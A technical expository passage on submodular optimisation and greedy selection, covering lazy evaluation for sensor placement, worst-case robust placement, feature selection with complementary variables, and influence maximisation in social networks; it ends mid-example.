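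CELF keeps the locations in order of their most recently computed gains. Suppose the top three gains are 50, 40 and 30. CELF picks the first location and recomputes only the second, whose gain turns out to have fallen to 35. Because returns diminish, the third location and all those below it still have gains of at most 30. CELF can therefore pick the second location without recomputing the gains of the other 12,000. If the second gain had fallen to 20, CELF would have moved that location down the list and recomputed the third. It chooses the same set as plain greedy, apart from ties. If returns could increase, an old gain might be too low, and CELF could miss the best location.

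The time saved depends on the problem. Leskovec and colleagues also applied the method to choosing which blogs to read in order to catch stories early, using hyperlinks between posts to trace how information spreads (Leskovec 2017, lecture slides). Plain greedy took about four and a half hours to choose 100 blogs, while CELF took 23 seconds, which is 700 times faster. In a study of temperature sensors, lazy evaluation reduced the number of computations by only a factor of six.

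When sensors differ in price, CELF runs twice, ranking sensors once by gain and once by gain per unit of cost, and keeps the better set. *Submodularity in Action* (Tohidi, Amiri and colleagues, 2020) reports that this set is guaranteed to achieve at least about 32% of the optimal value.

Krause and colleagues compared their finished placements with an upper bound on the optimum, calculated from the largest remaining gains, and showed that the placements usually reached at least 95% of the optimum, far above the guaranteed 63%. A utility could apply the same check to sensors that an engineer had placed by hand. The 95% is relative to the best placement for the simulated scenarios, with every scenario equally likely, and does not measure how well the simulator matches the real pipes.

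### What a temperature sensor reveals

A thermometer provides some information about places nearby, whereas a water sensor either detects a contaminant or does not. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, studied how to place thermometers so that their readings predict the temperature everywhere else. They used data from 54 sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley.

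They modelled the temperatures as a Gaussian process, which means that the temperatures at any finite set of locations follow a joint normal distribution. Given the covariances between locations, the model predicts the temperature at an unmonitored location and gives a variance for the prediction. This variance depends on the sensors' locations but not on their readings, so one can compare placements before installing anything.

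An obvious objective is the entropy of the chosen locations, H(A). Once the sensors in A have been read, the remaining entropy of a single location y is half the logarithm of the prediction's variance, plus a constant. Greedy selection therefore adds the location that the existing sensors leave most uncertain. The total entropy of all locations is fixed, so maximising H(A) also minimises the remaining entropy of the unmonitored locations.

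In practice, the entropy objective pushes sensors to the edges of the room, because the locations hardest to predict from one another are far apart. Part of the range of a sensor against the wall is wasted outside the room. The objective counts all the uncertainty a sensor removes at its own location, even if its reading is useless for predicting any other location.

Krause and colleagues instead used mutual information, which William Caselton and James Zidek had proposed in 1984. It measures how much the sensors reduce uncertainty about the unmonitored locations:

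MI(A) = H(rest) − H(rest | A)

where "rest" means every location outside A. The gain from adding location y is H(y | A) − H(y | the other unmonitored locations). The first term is the entropy rule. The second favours a location that the remaining ones could predict well, which is usually a central one.

Mutual information is submodular because both terms of the gain make it shrink as A grows. The first term falls because more sensors leave less uncertainty about y. The second term, which is subtracted, rises because fewer unmonitored locations remain to predict y from.

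But mutual information is not monotone. Suppose there are three locations in a row, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.36 between the two ends. A sensor in the middle provides 0.54 bits about the other two, and a sensor at one end provides 0.32. If we add an end sensor to the middle one, only the other end is left to predict, and the value drops from 0.54 to 0.32. With sensors at all three, nothing is left to predict, so the value is zero. In the laboratory data, too, the mutual information of the greedy algorithm's selection first rose and then fell.

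Greedy selection still has a slightly weaker guarantee, because the proof uses monotonicity only when it adds the greedy picks to the best set. The combined set has at most 2k sensors, so the function only needs to be close to monotone up to that size. Krause and colleagues prove that it is if the sensors have some measurement noise and the map of locations is fine enough. With thousands of unmonitored points, turning one of them into a sensor removes very little from what is left to predict. If adding a sensor to a set of up to 2k never lowers the value by more than ε, greedy selection achieves at least (1 − 1/e) × (the best value − kε), the same guarantee as when its picks are slightly wrong.

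The proof requires a very fine grid, with spacing roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number of sensors. Doubling the number of sensors therefore requires a grid about eight times finer in each direction. Krause and colleagues expect this to be far stricter than necessary, because the worst case puts sensors almost on top of one another, which neither greedy selection nor the best placement is likely to do. When they placed up to five sensors among only 16 locations, few enough to find the best set, greedy selection always came within 5% of the best set's score.

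Placing sensors by mutual information also gave more accurate temperature predictions than placing them by entropy, with fewer sensors. In the 1990s, Caselton, Zidek and others had argued against using mutual information when the monitored locations hold much of the total uncertainty, because it leaves out the value of knowing the temperature at the sensors themselves. That matters if those are the places of interest. They also pointed out that it needs an accurate model of every location. Krause and colleagues reply that methods for estimating such models have since improved, and that mutual information did better on several practical problems even when every location was a possible sensor site.

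Entropy is not always monotone. Dutta and colleagues note that the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative when other readings almost determine it, so adding a nearly redundant sensor can lower the total entropy.

### Planning for the worst case

The expected reduction in harm is a sensible objective if contamination happens by accident. *Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) points out that the 2006 competition focused on random, accidental contamination. An attacker who knew where the sensors were would choose the scenario the sensors handle worst. To guard against this, the water utility should maximise the smallest reduction in harm over all scenarios rather than the average.

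With this change, the objective is no longer submodular, for the same reason as when an editor scores a briefing by the reader who learns less. Suppose sensor a catches only scenario 1, sensor b catches only scenario 2, and catching a scenario is worth 1. The worst-case value is 0 with either sensor alone and 1 with both. The sensors are therefore complements, so the submodularity ratio is 0 and greedy has no guarantee.

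Krause, McMahan and colleagues observe in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security* that greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly when the goal is to maximise the minimum score across scenarios. Suppose sensor a scores 1 in the first of two scenarios and 0 in the second, and sensor b does the reverse. A third sensor detects both scenarios, but so late that it scores only 0.01 in each. With two sensors to place, greedy selection picks the third sensor first, because it is the only one that raises the minimum. It then has room for only one of a and b, so the minimum stays at 0.01, while a and b together would have scored 1. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number makes the result as bad as we like.

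No efficient algorithm can fix this with the same number of sensors unless P = NP. When each scenario is either caught or missed, the worst-case value is above zero only if the sensors catch every scenario. Deciding whether k sensors can do that is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the best worst-case value would solve set cover, because the placement it returned would have a value above zero exactly when k sensors are enough.

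Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, get around this by allowing more sensors. Their algorithm, called SATURATE, searches for the highest worst-case value it can reach:

1. It sets a target c for the value in every scenario.
2. It caps each scenario's value at c and averages the capped values. Capping and averaging both preserve submodularity, so greedy selection works well on this new objective.
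3. It adds sensors greedily until the average reaches c, which can only happen when every scenario has reached c.
4. If this takes more than α times k sensors, the target was too high, and SATURATE tries a lower one. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

In the example with a target of 1, sensors a and b each raise the capped average by 0.5, and the late sensor raises it by only 0.01. The greedy algorithm therefore picks a and then b. Without the cap, a very large value in one scenario could make up for missing another.

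The final placement is at least as good in the worst case as the best placement of k sensors, though it may use up to αk. We can estimate α from the guarantee for extra greedy picks. If k sensors could catch all m scenarios, then after ℓ greedy picks the share still uncaught is less than e^(−ℓ/k). After about k × ln(m) picks that share is below 1/m, which means no scenario is left, so α is about ln(m). This is about 7 for 1,000 all-or-nothing scenarios and about 15 for the 3.6 million in the water network. α grows slowly, and Krause and colleagues call it small, but a utility that can afford 20 sensors may have no use for a guarantee that could require 300. They also report that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better.

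The distinction between average and worst-case objectives also applies to sensor failures. If a particular set of sensors fails, the value of the remaining sensors is still a submodular function of the original choice. If failures are random, the expected value is an average of such functions, and the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee. If an attacker can choose which sensors to disable, the objective is again a minimum over such functions and needs a method like SATURATE.

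### Two objectives that look alike

In control engineering, diminishing returns can disappear after a less obvious change than replacing an average with a minimum, such as using a different summary of the same matrix as the objective. The survey by Dutta and colleagues lists two such cases.

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing system from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the system's state (a list of numbers such as position and speed), then corrects the prediction using the sensors. It also keeps an error covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain its estimate is. Each sensor adds its own contribution to the inverse of this matrix, called the information matrix. The logarithm of the information matrix's determinant is submodular. It measures how small the region is in which the true state probably lies, and it equals minus twice the entropy of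 the estimate, up to a constant. But objectives based on the size of the steady-state error covariance, the uncertainty the filter settles down to after running for a long time, are in general neither submodular nor supermodular.

A small example shows why. A system has two independent quantities, x with variance 1 and y with variance 10. Both take new random values at every step, so the filter is in its steady state from the start. One available sensor measures x with noise variance 1/9, and the other measures x + y with noise variance 1.

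| Sensors | Average error variance | Determinant of information matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.500 | 0.1 |
| x only | 5.050 | 1.0 |
| Sum only | 1.292 | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.545 | 11.1 |

The x sensor reduces the average error variance by 0.45 when used alone and by about 0.75 when added after the sum sensor, because knowing x makes it possible to subtract x from the sum and find y. The two sensors are therefore complements under this objective. But the x sensor multiplies the determinant by 10 when used alone and by 9.25 when added after the sum sensor, so its gain in the logarithm falls, as submodularity requires.

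The other case is about choosing actuators, the motors or valves that steer a system, instead of sensors. If the matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and the columns of B describe how each chosen actuator pushes it, the controllability Gramian over T steps is

W = the sum, for t from 0 to T − 1, of Aᵗ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ᵗ

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. The Gramian describes how far a fixed amount of energy can move the system in each direction. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the actuators can steer at all, and the logarithm of its determinant measures the volume of states within reach. Both are submodular. The average energy needed to reach a state one unit away depends on the inverse of W, and savings in that energy do not always have diminishing returns.

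The numbers in the table also fit this case, for a vehicle that has a forward thruster and a weak sideways one and may add a strong forward thruster, a diagonal one, or both. The first column of numbers is then the average energy, and the second is the determinant of W. The diagonal thruster helps the vehicle move sideways but also causes forward motion that has to be cancelled, which takes little energy with the strong forward thruster. Each of the two added thrusters is therefore worth more when the other is present.

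An engineer can optimise the log-determinant and keep the greedy guarantee, but the guarantee applies to the log-determinant, not the average error. The two measures can rank sensors differently. Suppose a third sensor in the example reduces the variance of y from 10 to 2. It lowers the average error by 4, against 0.45 for the x sensor. But it multiplies the determinant by only 5, against 10, so greedy selection would choose the x sensor if only those two were available. The same percentage reduction in either variance changes the log-determinant by the same amount, even if that variance was already small.

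Finding out whether a proxy is good enough therefore requires measuring the quantity it stands in for. Tohidi and colleagues describe such a test for radar systems with several transmitters and receivers. They wanted to choose pulses and receivers that kept the mean-square error of the estimates low. This error is not submodular, so they used a submodular proxy that is higher when the measurements are closer to perpendicular and so repeat one another less. In a simulation with four receivers and four transmitters, each sending four pulses, the greedy selection's actual mean-square error was very close to the lowest found by exhaustive search.

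## Choosing variables for a prediction

Choosing which tests to run on a patient is much like placing sensors. Doctors can take only a few measurements and want the ones that best predict an outcome, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. Statisticians call this feature selection or subset selection. Unlike in most sensor problems, the variables are often complements, meaning that a measurement that is useless on its own can make another one informative. Greedy selection may then pick neither.

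### When measurements only overlap

Mutual information, the objective for placing thermometers, can also score a set of measurements A by how much reading them reduces the uncertainty about an outcome Y:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The mutual information between A and the target Y never falls as A grows, unlike in the thermometer example, because adding a measurement leaves Y unchanged. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that it is also submodular if the measurements are independent given Y. Two medical tests meet this condition if their errors are unrelated.

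The proof rests on the symmetry of mutual information, which also equals H(A) − H(A | Y). If the measurements are independent given Y, then H(A | Y) is the sum of H(X | Y) over the measurements X in A, and a sum of fixed amounts is modular. H(A) is submodular, and subtracting a modular function leaves it so. The gain from adding a measurement X is

H(X | A) − H(X | Y)

As A grows, the first term can fall but not rise, while the second, the noise in X itself, stays the same. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and each test is right 80% of the time. One test then gives 0.28 bits of information about the disease, and a second adds only 0.18.

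Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of prediction model, assume this independence, so greedy selection of their variables has the usual 63% guarantee. Krause and Guestrin also show that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, because the problem includes coverage as a special case. For example, if each fact is a hidden coin flip and each measurement reveals some of the coins, the information from a set of measurements is the number of different coins they reveal.

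Independence guarantees diminishing returns, but returns can also diminish without it. Two tests that always make the same errors are not independent given the disease, but the second adds no information after the first, so returns still diminish. Krause and Guestrin also tried greedy selection on a model of laboratory temperatures that broke the independence assumption by linking neighbouring sensors directly. The chosen sensors still predicted regional temperatures well, with an error rate below 20%. A simpler model that satisfied the assumption never reached an error rate that low.

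### A pair that greedy selection cannot see

A factory makes bolts and nuts in two sizes, and a machine picks one bolt and one nut at random. We want to predict whether they fit. Neither size alone helps, because the other part is equally likely to match it or not, but the two sizes together determine whether the parts fit.

If X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips and Y is their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), then each flip alone provides 0 bits of information about Y, but the pair provides 1 bit. Krause and Guestrin use this example to show that information gain is not submodular in general. The flips are no longer independent once Y is known, because either one then determines the other.

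Suppose there is also a third measurement X3, a copy of Y that is right 60% of the time. With k = 2, greedy selection takes X3 first, because it carries about 0.03 bits about Y and each coin alone carries none. Neither coin on its own adds anything to X3, so greedy ends with 3% of the information that the two coins would have provided together. If X3 were right only 51% of the time, this would fall to 0.03%.

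Using the largest remaining gains to check the finished selection also fails. After X3 is chosen, those gains are all zero, so the check would wrongly indicate that 0.03 bits is the optimum. If the greedy algorithm adds X1 as its second variable anyway, the gain from X2 rises from 0 to 0.97 bits, but the selection is already full. The same problem occurs with documents that answer a question only when read together.

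### Suppressor variables in linear regression

Complements also occur in linear regression, not just in contrived examples like exclusive-or. Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the best such sum explains. Adding a variable never lowers R², but R² is not submodular.

*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three variables, which we can picture as microphones used to predict a faint voice. Microphone A picks up only a loud hum. Microphone B picks up the same hum and a little of the voice (0.1 × voice + 0.995 × hum). Microphone C picks up twice as much of the voice as B, mixed with unrelated noise.

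| Microphones | Variance of the voice explained |
|---|---|
| A | 0% |
| B | 1% |
| C | 4% |
| C and A | 4% |
| C and B | 4.9% |
| A and B | 100% |

Greedy selection picks C and then B, which together explain 4.9% of the variance. The best pair is A and B, because subtracting the hum from B leaves only the voice. Statisticians call A a suppressor variable because it has no correlation with the outcome but removes noise from another variable. A explains none of the variance on its own, but adding it to B raises the share explained by 99 percentage points. As the voice in B and C gets fainter, the share explained by greedy selection approaches zero, while A and B together still explain all the variance.

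Das and Kempe had shown earlier that R² is submodular if no variable acts as a suppressor, whichever others are already in the set, but real data rarely meet this condition. In *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), they set out to explain why greedy selection still works well on most regression problems. They defined the submodularity ratio g as the smallest value, across groups of variables, of the sum of the variables' separate gains divided by their joint gain. They then proved that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−g) of the best R² possible with the same number of variables.

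They also bounded the ratio using correlations alone. Suppose every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. For a group of variables, let b be the list of their correlations with the outcome, and C the matrix of their correlations with one another. Their separate R² values add up to bᵀb, and their joint R² is bᵀC⁻¹b. The joint R² is at most 1/λ times the sum of the separate values, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The separate gains therefore add up to at least λ times the joint gain, so λ is a lower bound on the ratio.

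The calculation above covers groups added to an empty set. If the set already contains some variables, the same calculation applies to the part of each new variable that cannot be predicted from them. Das and Kempe prove that removing the predictable parts and rescaling what remains never lowers the smallest eigenvalue. Greedy selection of k variables therefore guarantees at least a fraction 1 − e^(−λ) of the optimum, where λ is now the smallest eigenvalue across all groups of 2k variables.

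The eigenvalue is the smallest variance of any weighted sum of the variables whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is close to 0 when the variables can nearly cancel one another out. For uncorrelated variables it is 1. For the microphones it is about 0.005, because A and B are almost identical and their difference has very little variance. The ratio itself is about 0.01, which guarantees 1% of the best R².

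Small measurement errors easily disrupt a cancellation this precise. To recover the voice, the regression has to multiply both signals by about ten, which magnifies any errors in them. If A and B each have independent measurement noise with just 1% of the variance of the original signal, their joint R² drops from 100% to 34%. Such noise also raises the smallest eigenvalue, which limits how extreme suppression can be in data from imperfect instruments.

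A small eigenvalue does not always make greedy selection perform badly. Two thermometers with a correlation of 0.995 have the same eigenvalue of 0.005. But if each has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, one alone explains 81% of the outcome's variance and the two together explain 81.2%. They are near-duplicates, which greedy selection handles well. The eigenvalue depends only on the correlations among the variables, while the ratio also depends on their correlations with the outcome.

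### Greedy selection against the optimum

Das and Kempe compared four methods with the true optimum, which they found by trying every set:

- Forward regression is ordinary greedy selection. It refits the model with each candidate variable and keeps the one that raises R² most.
- Orthogonal matching pursuit looks at the errors of the current model and adds the variable most correlated with them. It refits the model only once per step, so it is much faster.
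- Lasso fits all variables at once with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. The user controls the number of variables only indirectly, by adjusting the penalty.
- The simplest method ranks the variables by their individual R² and takes the top k.

One dataset described Boston house prices with 15 variables, and another had 29 World Bank indicators for predicting life expectancy in 65 countries. The third was synthetic, with 29 variables and correlations of 0.6. Das and Kempe used so few variables because they had to find the optimum and the ratio by brute force. For k from 2 to 8, forward regression was optimal or nearly so on all three datasets. Orthogonal matching pursuit was slightly worse, lasso was somewhat worse than that, and ranking variables individually was the worst.

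The guarantees were much lower than these results. On the real data the ratio was mostly below 0.4, and a ratio of 0.4 guarantees only about 33% of the optimum. The eigenvalue bounds were weaker still. In the synthetic data the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix was about 0.11, which guarantees only about 10% of the optimum, although the ratio was close to 1.

The gap is partly because the ratio is a worst case over all groups of variables, including groups that add little to R². Das and Kempe recalculated the ratio for the real data, leaving out groups that would raise the current R² by less than 20%. These groups can be left out because if the variables greedy is missing from the best set form such a group, greedy has already reached at least 83% of the optimum. The ratio for the remaining groups was at least 0.8, which raises the guarantee to 55%.

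These experiments measured R² on the same data used to choose the variables. They therefore show that greedy selection optimises R² well, but not how well the chosen variables predict new cases. Adding a variable can never reduce R² on the original data, so the objective is monotone. But an extra variable can worsen predictions on new data, which are what people care about, because the model may fit accidents of the sample.

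### Beyond linear regression

Many predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether an email is spam, and linear regression suits them poorly. Logistic regression predicts a probability instead. The usual measure of its fit is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to what happened. No simple matrix formula gives the maximum log-likelihood, so the eigenvalue argument does not apply directly.

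Elenberg and colleagues replaced the eigenvalues with limits on how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the coefficients change. Among models with few variables, M is the largest curvature and m is the smallest. For a variable j that the current model leaves out, s(j) is the slope of the log-likelihood in the direction of j's coefficient. Adding j alone improves the fit by at least s(j)²/(2M), because the curvature is at most M. Adding a group of variables improves it by at most the sum of s(j)²/(2m) over the group. The submodularity ratio, which is the sum of the separate gains divided by the joint gain, is therefore at least m/M.

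Both forward selection and orthogonal matching pursuit therefore guarantee at least a fraction 1 − e^(−m/M) of the best improvement over a model without variables. For linear regression, this recovers the eigenvalue bound and improves on Das and Kempe's guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit. Statisticians often add a penalty on the squares of the coefficients anyway, and this keeps m above zero, but the guarantee then applies to the penalised fit.

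Elenberg and colleagues also tested the methods on new data. In simulations with 200 correlated variables, 50 of which truly affected the outcome, the greedy methods outperformed lasso but began to fit noise in the training data after about 50 picks. On a collection of news articles with 47,236 variables, forward selection was too slow to run. Orthogonal matching pursuit scored higher than lasso on the objective, log-likelihood, but with 300 variables all the methods they ran classified new articles about equally well.

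### Repairs and their price

Greedy selection could add two variables at a time, choosing the pair with the largest joint gain. It would then find the two coins at once. With 1,000 variables, though, it would have to evaluate 499,500 pairs at the first step instead of 1,000 single variables. And if the gains are estimated from limited data, some pairs will look informative by chance.

A search through pairs can still miss larger groups of variables. If Y depends on whether the number of heads among three coins is odd or even, every pair of coins carries 0 bits of information about Y. Finding the coins requires a search through triples, and 1,000 variables form 166 million of them. A search through groups of any fixed size has the same weakness, because Y can depend in this way on one more coin than each group contains.

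A more selective approach adds an item together with others that can raise its gain. Let d be the largest number of other items that can raise any one item's gain. Bai and Bilmes (2018), in *Greed is Still Good*, review an algorithm of this kind that guarantees 1/(d + 2) of the optimum under a size limit. For the coins and the noisy copy, d is 1, so the guarantee is one third. The algorithm's running time grows with 2^d, and finding d is intractable in general. If every item can raise the gain of every other, even slightly, d is one less than the number of items on the list, and the guarantee is almost worthless.

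Bai and Bilmes propose splitting the objective into a submodular part, which captures overlap, and a supermodular part, which captures complements. Both parts must be monotone. Each has a curvature that takes only about two evaluations per item to compute. For the submodular part it is the usual curvature c. For the supermodular part, divide each item's value alone by its gain when all other items are present, and let q be 1 minus the smallest of these fractions. Greedy selection under a size limit then guarantees

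(1 − e^(−(1−q)c)) / c

If every item's standalone value in the supermodular part is at least half of its largest gain there, q is at most 0.5, and the guarantee is at least 39% even when c is 1. If some item has no standalone value in that part but gains value from the others, q is 1 and the guarantee is zero. Bai and Bilmes prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 1 − q for all such objectives.

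The guarantee also depends on how the designer splits the objective. The claim and rebuttal are worth 1 each alone and 4 together. One natural split puts the standalone values in the submodular part and a bonus of 2 for the pair in the supermodular part. Neither item earns the bonus alone, so q is 1 and there is no guarantee. However, the whole function is supermodular, so the designer can instead put all of it in the supermodular part. Each item is then worth 1 alone and adds 3 when the other is already chosen, which makes q equal to 2/3 and guarantees a third of the optimum. No split gives a guarantee for the exclusive-or, because a coin is worthless alone and must therefore be worthless alone in both parts. Bai and Bilmes show that some monotone functions have no such split.

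The remaining option is to estimate the submodularity ratio directly, but Bai and Bilmes prove that this can require exponentially many evaluations. In their proof, which uses another hidden set, every set is worth the number of items it contains, except for one secret set of half the items, which is worth one less. The ratio is 1 without the exception and at most 0.5 with it, and finding out whether the exception exists requires searching through an enormous number of sets. In regression, the smallest eigenvalue for groups of 2k variables is also NP-hard to find. The smallest eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix is easy to compute and gives a lower bound, but it is close to zero whenever any variables nearly duplicate one another.

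### Testing whether returns diminish

A user might settle for a simpler check of whether a function is submodular or far from it. In 2010, C. Seshadhri and Jan Vondrák asked whether an efficient test exists. Their test picks sets and pairs of items at random and checks the two-item inequality for each. It needs far fewer evaluations than there are sets, but still far too many for long lists.

Palit and Yoshida (2026), in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable*, proved that no test can do much better. Every reliable test needs at least 2^(√n/5) evaluations for a list of n items, even if it chooses each evaluation based on earlier results. That is about a million evaluations for 10,000 items and a trillion for 40,000. The hard-to-test functions in their proof violate the inequality only at rare, random places, so a test is unlikely to find a violation. Yet removing all the violations would require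 changing a fixed fraction of the function's values.

This result is less discouraging for greedy selection than it sounds, because it measures a function's distance from submodularity by how many values would have to change, not by how much. The hard functions differ from submodular ones by only 2^(1−n). For any list of reasonable length, that is too small to affect greedy's guarantee much. Palit and Yoshida note that if we instead measure distance by the average difference in value, there are tests whose number of evaluations does not depend on the length of the list.

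But an average over all sets can hide failures of submodularity among the small sets that someone could actually choose. Suppose a set's value is the square of the number of items in it, up to ten items, and stays at 100 for larger sets. If there are 1,000 items to choose from, almost every set has more than ten. On average, the function is therefore almost identical to one that gives every non-empty set a value of 100, which is submodular. Yet for someone who can choose only ten items, each item adds more value than the one before.

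## Choosing whom to inform in a social network

A health agency wants to train k people to pass on its advice, chosen so that it reaches as many people as possible. Each of them may start a long chain of retellings, so it is not obvious that adding people has diminishing returns. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, proved that it does in two standard models of how ideas spread, so greedy selection guarantees about 63% of the best possible reach. They took the problem from marketing, where Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson had asked which customers to give free samples when relying on word of mouth to reach the others.

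### Two models of word of mouth

In both models, the chosen people (the seeds) have the information at the start, and nobody who has it ever loses it.

In the independent cascade model, each person who has just received the information gets one chance to pass it to each friend who doesn't have it yet. An attempt by person v to inform friend w succeeds with probability p(v, w), whatever has happened before. The process ends when a round of attempts informs nobody new.

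In the linear threshold model, the influence of friends adds up. Person v gives each friend a weight, and the weights total at most 1. Person v also has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Once the total weight of the friends who have adopted the idea reaches that threshold, v adopts it too. The random draw represents the chooser's ignorance of how easily v is persuaded.

The value σ(A) of a seed set A is the expected number of people who have the information at the end. An extra seed never reduces it, so σ is monotone. To prove that σ is submodular in the independent cascade model, Kempe and colleagues imagine flipping a coin for each link before the process starts, to decide whether an attempt along that link would succeed. Links on which an attempt would succeed are called live. Flipping the coins early doesn't affect the outcome, because a coin's result doesn't depend on when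 it is flipped.

Once we know which links are live, a person receives the information exactly when a path of live links leads to them from a seed. Each seed reaches a fixed set of people, and a group of seeds reaches the union of their sets. The number of people reached is therefore a coverage function, with people in place of facts. The expected spread σ is the average of these coverage functions over all patterns of live links, weighted by each pattern's probability. Coverage functions are submodular, and an average of submodular functions is submodular, so σ is too.

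In the linear threshold model, fixing the thresholds in advance does not establish submodularity. Suppose a person C gives each of two friends, A and B, a weight of 0.5. If C's threshold is 0.7, C adopts only when both A and B have adopted, which makes them complements. If the threshold is 0.3, either friend is enough. Averaged over all thresholds, each friend raises C's chance of adopting by 0.5, whether or not the other has adopted.

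Kempe and colleagues instead let each person listen to at most one friend, picked at random with a probability equal to that friend's weight. C then listens to A half the time and to B half the time, so C adopts with probability 0.5 if one of them has adopted and 1 if both have, as before. In general, the chance that v listens to someone who has adopted is the total weight of v's friends who have adopted. This is also the chance that v's threshold is no higher than that total, so the two processes reach the same people with the same probabilities. Once everyone's choice of friend is fixed, the spread is again a coverage function.

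A network with 100 links has more than 10³⁰ patterns of live links, so Kempe and colleagues estimated σ by simulating the process 10,000 times for each seed set. The journal version of *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015) explains a faster method, due to Borgs and colleagues, that works backwards. It picks a random person, follows live links back from them, and lists everyone who would have reached them. After many repetitions, the share of lists that contain at least one seed estimates the share of the network that the seeds reach. Greedy selection then picks seeds to cover as many lists as possible, and the running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

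### Popular people know the same people

Kempe and colleagues tested greedy selection on a network of 10,748 physicists in which co-authors were linked. They compared it with choosing the people with the most links, those with the shortest average distance to everyone else, and people at random. In the linear threshold model, with up to 30 people chosen, greedy selection reached about 18% more people than choosing by number of links and over 40% more than choosing by average distance.

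The best-connected physicists tend to cluster, so seeding all of them reaches few extra people. The effect was clearest in the independent cascade model when each joint paper gave one author a 10% chance of influencing the other. The first seed reached almost a quarter of the network, including most of the other well-connected people. Seeding those people as well added almost nothing, and beyond 12 seeds, choosing people at random worked better than choosing the best-connected.

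Kempe and colleagues used the same models to guide greedy selection and to score the results, and they set the link strengths by simple rules instead of estimating them from data. The experiment therefore shows how well greedy selection solves the modelled problem, but not that physicists pass on ideas as the models assume.

### When diminishing returns in each person are enough

The two models are special cases of a more general one, in which each person can have any response function, which gives the probability that the person adopts once a particular set of friends has adopted. Kempe and colleagues conjectured that if every response function is monotone and submodular, the expected spread through the whole network is too. Mossel and Roch (2009) proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. Suppose each of two friends alone would persuade C with probability 10%. The theorem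 applies if both together persuade C with probability 15%, but not if they do so with probability 50%.

The proof must show that σ(A) + σ(B) ≥ σ(A ∪ B) + σ(A ∩ B) for any two seed sets. Mossel and Roch run the process from all four sets, with related random thresholds. Suppose the seeds in A give C a 50% chance of adopting, those in B also give 50%, and together they give 100%. If the runs from A and B use the same threshold for C, then half the time C adopts in neither run, yet C always adopts in the run from A ∪ B. So the run from B uses one minus the threshold, which has the same distribution. C then always adopts in exactly one of the runs from A and B, and together those runs reach everyone reached from A ∪ B. Reversing the thresholds throughout would spoil the comparison for A ∩ B, so the full proof adds the seeds in stages and reverses the thresholds only in the last stage.

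The objective stays submodular if the chooser gives some people more weight than others. It also stays submodular if people can lose interest and regain it, provided the aim is to maximise the total time that people spend interested. Kempe and colleagues handle this second case by treating each person at each time step as a separate member of a larger network.

### People who wait for two friends

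Diminishing returns fail when someone adopts only after two friends have. Suppose C adopts if and only if both A and B have. Seeding B alone adds one adopter, but seeding B after A adds two, because C then adopts as well. A and B are complements, like the two coins in the exclusive-or example.

Greedy selection can then do extremely badly. Suppose 1,000 people will each be persuaded only if both A and B are, while another person, D, can persuade one friend unaided. If we can choose two seeds, greedy selection picks D first, because D reaches two people, counting D, and anyone else alone reaches only one. The second seed adds one more, for a total of three, while A and B together would have reached 1,002.

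No other efficient method can solve the general problem either, unless P = NP. Kempe and colleagues prove this using set cover, the problem of deciding whether k of the available sets together include every element on a list. They represent each set and each element by a person, and each set-person always informs the people for its elements. They then add a huge crowd whose members, unless seeded directly, adopt only when all the element-people have. If k seeds can cover every element, the whole crowd adopts. Otherwise, only the seeded members do. An algorithm that guaranteed even a tiny fixed fraction of the best spread could distinguish these two cases and so solve set cover. For a network of n people, the best fraction that an efficient algorithm can guarantee is hardly better than 1/n, which informing a single person already achieves.

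The people in this proof's crowd each wait for all of their friends, which is more extreme than waiting for two. But Kempe and colleagues state that the problem is just as hard in simple models where everyone has a known threshold, such as one half. The linear threshold model avoids this difficulty only because its thresholds are unknown and uniformly distributed. If a survey showed that most people in a community needed two friends to go first, the guarantee would no longer hold.

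The right model depends on what is spreading. A person can learn the address of a clinic from one friend, but may want to see several friends change a habit before deciding whether to do the same.

### Choosing seeds from past records

So far the chooser has known how likely each link is to work. A charity may instead have only records of past campaigns, each listing the seeds and the number of people reached. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, proved that such records are not enough to choose good seeds, even for coverage functions. If the number of records grows only polynomially with the length of the list, no method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value. The records lack the necessary information, so unlimited computing time does not help.

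This seems to conflict with an earlier result that coverage functions are easy to learn. With enough records, a learner can predict the value of nearly every new set to within a few per cent, as long as the new sets come from the same source as the old ones.

An example shows why both results can be true. Suppose a charity works in ten towns, each with 100 possible seeds, and each seed reaches 100 people. In nine towns, all the seeds reach the same 100 people, while in the tenth, each seed reaches a different 100. The charity has never used more than one seed per town, so every past campaign reached exactly 100 people in each town it included. A learner can perfectly predict how many people a campaign will reach if it uses at most one seed per town.

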